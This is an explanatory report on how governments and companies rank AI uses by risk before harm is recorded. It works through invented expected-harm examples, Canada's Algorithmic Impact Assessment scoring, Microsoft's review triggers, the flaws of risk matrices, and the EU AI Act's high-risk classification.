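# Ranking AI Uses by Risk Before Harm Occurs: Methods and Their Track Record

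## Ranking AI uses by risk before harm is on record

Ranking AI uses by risk means sorting them by how much harm each could do, so that the riskiest get the closest scrutiny. Governments do this when they write laws, companies when they decide which projects need a review, and developers of large AI models when they choose which dangers to test for. Most of them have to do it with little or no record of accidents. A few years ago, a team deciding whether a chatbot for lonely teenagers deserved more scrutiny than a program for sorting job applications had to rely on argument and expert opinion, because it had nothing like the decades of crash data that insurers use to price car cover.

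Organisations rank AI uses by risk because they lack the resources to scrutinise them all closely. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice the 1,757 for the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies marked 445 of them "high-impact", a label that requires them to document measures such as testing and monitoring, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Even among these, more than 85% of the uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, argues that an organisation that tries to eliminate every risk will waste scarce resources, so it should start with the systems that pose the highest risk in their context of use.

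### Uses, models and capabilities

A use case is a particular purpose for which particular people use an AI system in a particular setting. A model is the trained software underneath, and a capability is something the software can do, such as summarising a document or holding a conversation. The same general-purpose model might sort job applications in an office and comfort a teenager at home, so it has no single level of risk. NIST adds that developers often do not know how customers will use their systems, and customers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered.

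A change in a rule's wording can also move a use up or down the ranking, even if the software stays the same. In 2024, US agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The 2025 rule covered only uses that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Of the roughly one thousand uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their flag, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, agencies gave the new wording as their reason.

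### Hazard, incident and expected harm

The most widely shared vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards.

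The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies mainly on press reports and other public documents, also counts "near harm" as an incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). It therefore lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, which the OECD would call a hazard if nobody was harmed. The OECD's definition of an incident is more useful for checking predictions because a risk ranking is a claim about harm.

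Likelihood is the chance that a given harm occurs within a stated period. Severity is how bad it would be. Risk is the two taken together, and in safety engineering the idea usually comes with a scenario attached: *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces to Kaplan and Garrick's work of 1981 the view that a risk consists of what can happen, how likely it is and what would follow. To compare risks, analysts often multiply:

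expected harm = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

The international risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends this kind of ordering, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts. Multiplying likelihood by severity has the known oddity of giving a 1% chance of a thousand deaths the same score as ten certain deaths, though many people would not rate the two equally.

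### Three uses and some invented numbers

Three uses of AI illustrate different risks. The first is software that an employer uses to read CVs and decide which applicants a recruiter sees. It might wrongly reject qualified people, perhaps mostly from one group. The second is a companion chatbot, a program built for personal conversation. Many of its users are teenagers, and it might encourage a user to self-harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a spring 2025 survey which found that 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions and 12% used them for emotional support. The third is a research assistant that answers biologists' questions and helps plan experiments. It might help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

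Every number in the table is invented and chosen for easy arithmetic. Each row describes one deployment over one year. The unit of severity is one qualified applicant wrongly rejected, and one death counts as 1,000 units.

| Use | Harm | Probability (invented) | Severity (invented) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | 100 qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 30% | 100 | 30 |
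| Biology research assistant | An outbreak that kills 1,000 people | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Companion chatbot | The death of one teenager | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

CV screening ranks first and the chatbot last, but a tenfold error in just one probability can change the ranking. If the chatbot's true figure is 10%, its expected harm is 100 and it moves from last to first. If the outbreak's true probability is 1 in 5,000, the biology assistant scores 200 and ranks first by a wide margin. If it is 1 in 500,000, the assistant scores 2 and ranks last.

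Whether experience would expose the mistake depends heavily on how common the harm is. Suppose a system runs for ten years without a bad event, and the years are independent. For CV screening, the chance of this is about 3% if the yearly probability of harm is 30%, and 74% if it is 3%, so a clean decade would be strong evidence that the team had guessed too high. For the chatbot, the chance is 90% at a yearly probability of 1% and 35% at 10%, so a clean decade would be only mild evidence. For the biology assistant, the two figures are 99.98% and 99.8%, so a clean decade would provide almost no evidence about which estimate was right. The ranking of rare catastrophes therefore has to rest on argument for far longer than anything else in the table.

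The ranking also depends on how severity is weighted. If a death counts as 10,000 rejected applicants instead of 1,000, the scores become 200 for the biology assistant, 100 for the chatbot and 30 for CV screening. CV screening drops from first to last, even though the facts are the same.

The table also leaves out how many systems of each kind are in use. A company reviewing its own products may care about only one deployment, but a regulator has to multiply each row by the number of deployments. On the original figures, a thousand CV screeners would pose more total risk than a handful of biology assistants.

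### What a successful prediction would require

Judging whether a ranking predicted well requires a dated version, fixed before the outcomes occurred. That version must name the uses and harms specifically enough that an outsider could later tell whether they occurred. "AI in health care is risky" is too vague, because almost any later event would fit it. Judging the ranking also requires a count of the systems in use and a record of what happened over a period long enough for the harm in question to appear.

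That count is the piece most often missing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a tally of failures alone cannot show which system is more dangerous, because a system that serves more users or drives more miles has more opportunities to fail. A tester needs the base rate, which is how often a kind of harm occurs among all systems or uses of a given type. Where only shares are available, a rougher measure is lift, a category's share of incidents divided by its share of systems in use. If CV screeners made up 10% of systems and 20% of incidents, their lift would be 2. If a ranking has predictive value, its upper tiers should have higher lift. It should also predict harm better than a simple method, such as ranking uses by how many people they reach.

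The chatbot example shows how much the denominator can change the conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase. They then estimated the totals from OpenAI's published figures, user numbers and web-traffic data. Bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7, while the conversations in which one could occur rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The estimate is shaky because it applies OpenAI's rates to every chatbot, including the character-based services popular with teenagers. The team's model assigned a 59% probability to use growing while harm per conversation fell, about 10% to both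 rising, and most of the remainder to "unclassifiable".

Across AI as a whole, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also found use growing substantially faster than incidents. Its incident index combines actual harms, misuse that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits, so it supports a claim about which is growing faster, but little more.

### Why the record is hard to read

**A ranking can look less accurate the more people act on it, because their precautions can prevent the harm it predicts.** In the invented table, the employer sees CV screening ranked first, audits the software and cuts the yearly probability of harm from 30% to 3%. Five years pass without harm, and a critic concludes that the ranking exaggerated the danger tenfold. The chatbot, ranked last, got no extra safeguards, so its harm still occurs at the original rate.

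Safeguards do shift the record in this way. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's disclosures that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers in about 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, and in about 8% by the last quarter of that year. Some deaths were already in the news by then, so this is not purely a case of advance warning. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that an index of incidents involving deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of people) dropped markedly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. Broader measures in 2022–2024, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, had no such effect. A low count in a high-ranked category could therefore mean that the forecast was wrong or that a safeguard worked.

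This problem has partial solutions. Forecasters can state what they expect to happen if nobody acts, and testers can compare places or firms that adopted a safeguard with those that did not. Near misses also help, since an attempt stopped by a safeguard may still leave a trace.

Some harms are recorded far more easily than others. News-based databases capture sudden, dramatic events reported in English more often than slow, diffuse ones. A teenager's death may lead to a lawsuit and headlines, while a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to log a harm spread over thousands of people when no single victim can identify it. Misuse of the biology assistant is hard to record because attackers act in secret and failed attempts go unreported.

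Specialised catalogues also have gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), draws its largest block of entries from one research site. It also leaves out non-generative systems that rank people or decide eligibility, so its counts cannot support conclusions about automated discrimination in general.

Self-driving cars are a rare case where the distortion can be measured, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a statistically significant match. If press-based counts track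 the official record this poorly for car crashes, which are public and physical, there is little reason to trust them more for CV screening.

**Many "advance" lists came after the first incidents.** *Article 7* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to weigh, among other criteria, the harm a use has already caused when it considers adding that use to the high-risk list. That is sensible lawmaking, but a list based partly on past cases will naturally "predict" that similar ones will follow. Anyone who warned in 2024 about algorithms that detect benefit fraud could point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had helped to accuse families wrongly and over which the government had resigned. A fair test counts only incidents after the list's date and reports separately on kinds of harm that had no precedent at that time.

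No body of evidence meets all these conditions. The available evidence includes dated documents (laws, questionnaires, company policies and expert surveys) and incident databases to compare them with, but the databases lack reliable denominators. A few fields have compulsory reporting, and some developers publish usage figures. There are also forecasts with explicit deadlines, and individual cases in which investigators or courts have reconstructed what people knew beforehand.

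## Screening questionnaires, risk scores and risk matrices

Organizations often sort proposed AI projects by giving each project team a form. The team describes its system and answers a fixed set of questions, and the answers determine whether the project goes ahead, needs extra safeguards or goes to senior reviewers. Some forms turn the answers into a score. Others list a few triggers, any one of which sends the project to senior reviewers. Many risk teams also compare projects using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other.

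### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, requires departments to complete a points-based questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put an automated decision system into production. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting NIST's risk framework to Canada. The directive covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. It does not apply to private companies or provincial governments.

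A department fills in the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final result. The current version has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026). The example questions below paraphrase the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

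| Risk area | Maximum points | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | Does the work attract intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits? |
| System | 17 | Is there a non-automated fallback if the system goes down? |
| Algorithm | 15 | Will the process be hard to explain? |
| Decision | 8 | Does the decision concern benefits, hiring, immigration or policing? |
| Impact | 52 | Can the department reverse the effects of the decision? |
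| Data | 55 | Does the system take in personal information? |

The online form adds up the risk points to give a raw score out of 169. It takes 15% off that score only if the project has at least 80% of the available mitigation points (62 out of 77). The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

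Suppose a project has 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points, it keeps that score and is in Level II, but a 62nd point lowers the score to 40.8, or 24%, and moves the project to Level I.

The level determines what the department must do. The table gives the main duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since amended the directive, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still lists a requirement that a human make the final decision at the top two levels.

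| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with each refusal | Individual, with each refusal | Individual, with each refusal |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
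| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Because the total combines points from all areas, a project's level depends heavily on matters other than what happens to people. The data questions alone carry more points than the impact questions. A project with the maximum on every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%. That would put it in Level II, where software may make the final decision, although no real project would score zero everywhere else.

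Teams that do not know an answer also score lower, because the Secretariat tells them to select the option with the fewest points. A team that has never checked whether an effect can be reversed therefore gets the same points as a team that has confirmed it can.

### An interview-scoring tool on the border between two levels

Departments have had to assess internal services such as hiring since the directive was revised in 2023 (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the questionnaire, completed it for a pilot of Knockri, a commercial product that transcribes candidates' recorded interview answers and scores them against a list of desired behaviours (*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*). The plan was for about 350 candidates. Human-resources staff would review all of them, and any candidate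 could choose an in-person assessment instead.

The team's answers gave the pilot 33 risk points. Sixteen came from four answers: outsiders had collected the training data, outsiders collected the input data, the product connected to other IT systems, and its users were not its developers. Seven questions about the consequences of the decision produced seven points, the lowest possible total. On economic interests, for instance, the team chose "little to no impact", reasoning that the number of job openings stays the same whichever selection method an employer uses. By that reasoning, no hiring software could affect anyone's economic interests, even if it chose unfairly between candidates.

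At the time, the form had lower maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, according to an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. On that scale, 33 risk points come to 26%, which is Level II. But the team also had 37 mitigation points, just above the 80% needed to lower the score, so it fell to 28, or 22%, and the pilot became Level I. With one fewer mitigation point, the pilot would have needed an expert review and a public notice.

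At least one answer looks wrong. The team wrote that the system would not use personal information as input, but the input was recordings of candidates speaking. Elsewhere on the form, the team described a privacy assessment of the personal information that Knockri would collect, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat later published its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*.

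Another department, PSPC, which handles federal pay, read one of the questions differently. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes an assistant that looks up pay rules and summarises old cases for staff. The pay team answered "yes" when asked whether the system would make assessments that require judgement or discretion, which added four points. The interview team answered "no", though scoring someone's behaviour in an interview seems to need at least as much judgement as finding the right clause in a pay agreement. The pay team also added three points for public scrutiny, which was reasonable after the failures of the Phoenix payroll system. With the same two answers, the interview team's raw score would have been 40. The deduction would have lowered it to 34 points, or 27%, which is still Level II.

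### Microsoft's triggers

Microsoft relies on triggers instead of points. Under the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, every AI system needs an impact assessment and a review before development starts, according to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023). A product team must also report a "Sensitive Use" if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could meet any of three conditions:

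- It could affect someone's legal position or access to things such as employment, credit, education or health care.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict or undermine human rights.

The report goes to the company's Office of Responsible AI. Reviewers there discuss the case with the product team and can set conditions, such as limits on who may buy the product and for what purpose. They take novel or disputed cases to more senior specialists and executives. Natasha Crampton, who led the office, gave an example in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022). Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice very close to a real speaker's. It had obvious uses in education and accessibility, but people could also use it to impersonate others. After the review, Microsoft restricted access to it, defined the acceptable uses in advance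 and added technical safeguards.

In Canada's system, mild answers elsewhere on the form can offset one serious answer. Triggers prevent this, but they only divide projects into those that need review and those that don't. They don't rank the projects that need review, and a company that puts AI into most of its products could have many of them.

The two systems would give very different results for the three uses in the invented table. A Canadian department that screened CVs with AI would have to complete the form, and the interview pilot suggests the result would be near the border between Levels I and II. A companion chatbot and a biology research assistant make no administrative decisions, so neither would normally need an assessment. Even if a department completed the form for the biology assistant, the answers would reflect little of its danger, because most of the impact questions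 concern the people a department makes decisions about. The most relevant question is whether malicious actors might exploit the system, with fraud as the example. Microsoft's triggers would apply to all three uses: CV screening because it affects access to employment, the chatbot because it could cause psychological injury, and the biology assistant because its misuse could cause physical injury. Reviewers would still have to decide which use to examine first.

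### What NIST and ISO 31000 leave to judgement

The two best-known general frameworks are less specific than either form. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the mapping stage, an organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. In the managing stage, it decides whether the project should proceed, then prioritises the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available to address them.

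NIST does not set a formula, a scale or a level of acceptable risk. It also lets organisations consider their available resources, so two with identical risk estimates could reasonably choose different priorities. One might start with a moderate risk that it can fix in a week and leave a larger one that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

ISO 31000, which covers risks of every kind, has a similar gap because each organisation sets its own criteria for how much risk it will accept. It then identifies its risks, analyses them in words or numbers, and compares the results with those criteria to decide which need treatment. A hospital and a games company could both follow the standard carefully and rank the same chatbot differently. That flexibility makes sense in a standard meant for everyone, but an outsider cannot tell from a company's compliance whether its ranking is any good.

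### The arithmetic of risk matrices

Many organisations fill this gap with a risk matrix. An assessor rates likelihood and severity, each from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings. Engineers do much the same in failure mode analysis, a method for listing the ways a system can break down. The bands below are invented and use the same units of severity as the earlier table, in which one death counts as 1,000.

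| Rating | Yearly probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under 10 |
| 2 | 1% to under 10% | 10 to 99 |
| 3 | 10% to under 30% | 100 to 999 |
| 4 | 30% to under 60% | 1,000 to 9,999 |
| 5 | 60% or more | 10,000 or more |

CV screening, with a 30% chance of 100 units of harm, gets a 4 for likelihood and a 3 for severity, for a score of 12. The chatbot, with a 1% chance of 1,000 units, gets a 2 and a 4, for a score of 8. The biology assistant, with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a million units, gets a 1 and a 5, for a score of 5. The matrix ranks the chatbot above the biology assistant, although the biology assistant's expected harm is twice as large (20 units against 10).

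The error arises because the ratings are ordinal, which means that they put the bands in order without measuring the distance between them. Severity 5 is not five times as bad as severity 1. In this example it is more than a thousand times as bad. Any other increasing set of numbers would preserve the order equally well, but the choice of numbers can change the ranking completely:

| Use | Expected harm | Score with severity labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Score with labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Score with labels 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 |
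|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | 30 | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| Biology research assistant | 20 | 5 | 16 | 81 |
| Companion chatbot | 10 | 8 | 16 | 54 |

The ranking of the three uses can change with the numbers chosen as labels, even when the information about the systems stays the same. With the usual labels, CV screening comes first and the biology assistant last. If each label is double the one before, all three uses tie. If each is triple the one before, the biology assistant comes first and CV screening last.

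The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. This is partly because very different risks can share a cell. The biology assistant scores 5 whether the yearly chance of an outbreak is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500,000, even though that difference moved it from first place to last in the original comparison.

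Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common. In his example, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, which gives four cells. A hazard below the cut on both counts is "low" risk, and a hazard above it on one count is "medium". If the probability and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, every "low" hazard has an expected harm (probability times severity) of at least 0.125, and every "medium" hazard has at most that much. For example, a hazard with probability 0.40 and severity 0.35 is "low" with an expected harm of 0.14, while one with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10 is "medium" with an expected harm of 0.065. Someone who dealt with the "medium" hazards first would get every comparison between the two groups backwards, while a coin toss would get about half of them right. AI risks may well follow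 a similar pattern, with many small errors and a few rare disasters.

Better design can prevent some of these errors, but it limits which risks can get the top rating. Cox proposed as a minimum standard that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. No cell in the lowest likelihood band can then belong to the top category, because that band includes probabilities close to zero and therefore expected harms close to zero. Under this rule a company could never give the outbreak its top rating, however many people might die. If the company gives it the top rating anyway, the colours no longer reliably separate large expected harms from small ones.

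Defenders of matrices reply that critics expect too much of a simple tool. Engineers, lawyers and managers can use a matrix to discuss the same list of risks and to record what they believed at the time. IEC 31010, a companion standard to ISO 31000 that covers assessment techniques, lists ease of use and quick ranking among the method's strengths, but warns that different raters often disagree. This defense is persuasive when people use the matrix only to start a discussion. It is much weaker when a company assigns reviews or budgets by score, because the score then determines which risks get attention. A team could keep the benefits and give later readers far more information by recording its actual estimates next to the ratings, such as "between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500,000" beside a "1".

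### Composite scores

Some researchers respond to the weaknesses of simple scores by building more elaborate ones. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) argue that existing frameworks don't let an engineer tell whether a chatbot's false statements are more dangerous than a recommendation system's declining accuracy. They used more than 1,200 recorded incidents to define 29 groups of technical weakness. To score each weakness, they combine its likelihood and impact using a curve that reflects risk aversion, then adjust the result for the setting, applicable governance rules, technical exposure, deployment conditions and the risk that remains after safeguards. They also vary the inputs in a simulation to estimate how much the score could change.

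The simulation improves on a matrix because it produces a range, which shows the uncertainty in guessed inputs better than a single number does. But the likelihoods cannot be calculated from incident records, because these lack a count of the systems in use. An assessor still has to judge the likelihoods, and five layers of adjustment make it harder for a reader to find the judgement that decided the result.

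### How consistently people score

Studies of scoring in other fields give little reason to expect assessors to agree. David Ball and John Watt, in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), examined how people rated hazards in public leisure activities. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after long reflection and training. Ball and Watt traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview, which clearer definitions of "likely" and "severe" would not remove.

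Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because its standard severity score, CVSS, has detailed instructions and professional users. Muhammad and colleagues cite it as an example of what AI lacks. But *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Julia Wunder and colleagues, 2024) asked 59 of these users to rate the same software flaws a second time, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Most users knew about the problems and still found the score useful.

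Evidence about AI forms is more limited. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* had 38 students work in teams to assess one of two imagined generative AI systems, using the Canadian form, a US government form or Microsoft's. The exercise changed some students' views of the risks and of AI experts' responsibility for dealing with them. Students also doubted how well the forms would help a team foresee harm. The study analysed these opinions, not the agreement between teams' scores. It therefore supports the claim that forms can prompt thought, but doesn't show whether their results are reliable.

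Practitioners also value being prompted by these assessments. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), AI practitioners and compliance experts expected to use an impact assessment report both while designing a system and for compliance before launch. Many companies that buy AI struggle to get the information they need from outside developers, because of trade secrecy or because the models are opaque, according to Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*. Some also reuse one assessment for several "comparable" uses without clear criteria for what makes them comparable.

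In Canada, staff of the department that wants the system complete the form, and a lower level means fewer duties for them. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, which drew on interviews with the officials who run the process, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024. The officials reported better answers from teams that combined several kinds of expertise. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since written a guide to improve the "consistency and quality" of responses, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Having two teams score the same project separately and publish both forms would check consistency more directly. In the interview pilot, a disagreement over a single mitigation point would have been enough to change the level.

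## Legal lists of high-risk uses: the EU AI Act and its counterparts

In Canada, the team that wants a system also scores it. A legislature can instead write the ranking into law, so that hiring software counts as risky whatever its makers think. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this with four risk tiers. It bans a few practices. Makers of high-risk systems may sell them if they meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For the third tier, the only duties are to inform people, for example that they are talking to a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on the remaining systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, most AI systems pose little or no risk.

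### How the Commission made the first list

The method appears in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the first draft of the law. The Commission, the EU body that proposes legislation, started from 132 uses of AI in a draft report by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. It added uses that the European Parliament, respondents to a public consultation and others had put forward. It then screened the pool against ten criteria, which amount to these questions:

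- How widely do people use the system, or how widely will they soon?
- Has it already caused harm or serious concern?
- How bad would the harm be?
- Could it affect many people, or whole groups?
- Could it cause more than one kind of harm?
- Do the people affected depend on the result, or can they opt out?
- Are they in a weak position compared with whoever uses the system?
- Can anyone reverse the outcome?
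- Do effective legal remedies exist?
- Does existing EU law already prevent most of the risk?

"Serious concern" was enough for the second question, so a use could qualify as high-risk with no recorded incidents. The Commission needed this flexibility because, as it acknowledged, "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, since there were few data and no system for monitoring such harm.

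Several of the listed uses had nevertheless already gone wrong in well-known cases by April 2021. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down women's CVs. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, US software that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. In August 2020, the UK government dropped exam grades set by an algorithm. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was a well-known case in welfare, and the Commission cited SyRI, another Dutch system, as an example of harmful social scoring.

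A background study for the Commission supports the same conclusion. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) found that bias and discrimination were the most widely documented risks to fundamental rights, and that law enforcement in more than half of the member states already used AI. Later incidents in hiring, policing and welfare are therefore weak evidence that the drafters foresaw harm. Critical infrastructure had no similarly prominent case, so its place on the list rested more on how much damage a failure in a power or water network could do.

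The Commission often left a use off the list because it thought other laws covered it. It omitted algorithmic trading, which EU financial rules already covered in detail, and election campaigns, which it expected new rules for online platforms and electronic privacy to cover. It also thought existing law was enough for brokering, taxation and emissions control, and saw too little evidence that AI had caused harm in those areas. A use's absence from the list therefore does not always mean that the Commission thought the risk was low.

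National governments and the Parliament then changed the draft. By late 2021, the Council of the EU (2021), which represents the governments, had added digital infrastructure to the high-risk list. The final list also includes systems meant to influence elections, which the Commission had left out. More than 60 campaign groups had asked for a ban on predictive policing, among other uses. The Commission preferred to regulate predictive policing, but the final law does ban some uses of AI to predict that a particular person will commit a crime.

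To calculate costs, the Commission also estimated that high-risk systems would make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. Applying the requirements to every AI application would have cost at most about €3 billion in 2025, and 5% to 15% of that gave a rounded range of €100 million to €500 million. The Commission reasoned that the share should be small because the high-risk tier was for exceptional circumstances, and it noted that lawmakers had not yet settled the list. The estimate shows how narrow the Commission meant the tier to be, but it can't serve as the denominator for lift because it wasn't based on a count of systems.

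### Taking a system through the law

Classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, which is what its provider (usually the developer) says it is for. Instructions, advertising and technical documents all count as evidence. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, sets out the Commission's reading of the rules, which does not bind the courts. Under that reading, a line in the terms of service will not exclude a high-risk use that the marketing promotes. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended.

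A team first checks its system against nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban, on AI-made intimate images, takes effect in December 2026.

If no ban applies, the team checks the product-safety route in Article 6(1). A system is high-risk under this route if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example.

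Annex III is the other way into the high-risk tier. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The annex lists specific uses within each of these areas, and it does not cover a system with any other purpose, however dangerous the system may be. For example, it covers software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores only companies.

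A system stays on the list even if a human reviewer is added. The European Commission reasons in the draft that a person's involvement cannot change the system's purpose. The US "principal basis" test, by contrast, depends on how much the AI's output affects the outcome.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can exempt an Annex III system that only does one of four limited jobs:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
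- **Improving finished human work**, such as flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- **Comparing finished decisions with past patterns**, such as looking for anomalies in a teacher's grading.
- **Preparing for an assessment**, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

The system only has to meet one of the four conditions, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is safe. But the Commission wants regulators to read the conditions narrowly. For example, software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" would fail the first condition, because the label is a judgement that could influence the decision.

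A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples, software checks whether a company's recruiters have departed from their usual pattern of decisions. The software could qualify under the third condition, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk.

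Small differences in design can determine a system's risk tier. A program that writes job descriptions from qualifications chosen by a recruiter can be exempt, but the Commission considers it high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a hiring system into modules that look harmless, because the Commission would assess them together.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database before it goes on the market. Regulators can ask for the written reasons, overrule the provider and fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

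### Classifying the three example uses

| Use | Usual position under the Act | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening | High-risk, under employment in Annex III | Limiting the software to a task such as converting file formats |
| Companion chatbot | Not high-risk, but users must know that it is AI | Reading emotions from a voice or face, or a claim to treat an illness |
| Biology research assistant | Not high-risk | Promoting it for a listed use, such as hiring |

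CV screening is the easiest to classify. The draft guidelines list software that ranks applicants as high-risk, even where recruiters can override the ranking. They also list software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers to decide who gets an interview. Canada's Knockri pilot also scored spoken answers but was rated Level I. Much of the difference arises because the Canadian score depended on details such as how many safeguards the team reported, while the EU classification depends on whether the software evaluates job applicants.

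In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual review of the lists, the European Commission concluded that most self-help chatbots match none of the uses in Annex III. Annex III includes emotion recognition, but only from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the way someone speaks. According to the draft guidelines, inferring emotions from the content of typed text does not count. The Commission's example concerns the tone of an article, but the same reasoning would seem to exclude a companion chatbot that guesses a lonely teenager's mood from their messages. A version that judged mood from the teenager's voice would be high-risk, although the danger to the teenager may be much the same.

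If a company marketed the chatbot as a treatment for depression, medical-device law would probably apply, and the chatbot could then count as high-risk through the product-safety route. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people might cover the most harmful chatbots. For an ordinary companion chatbot that makes no medical claims and reads only text, the main duty under the Act is to disclose that it is a machine.

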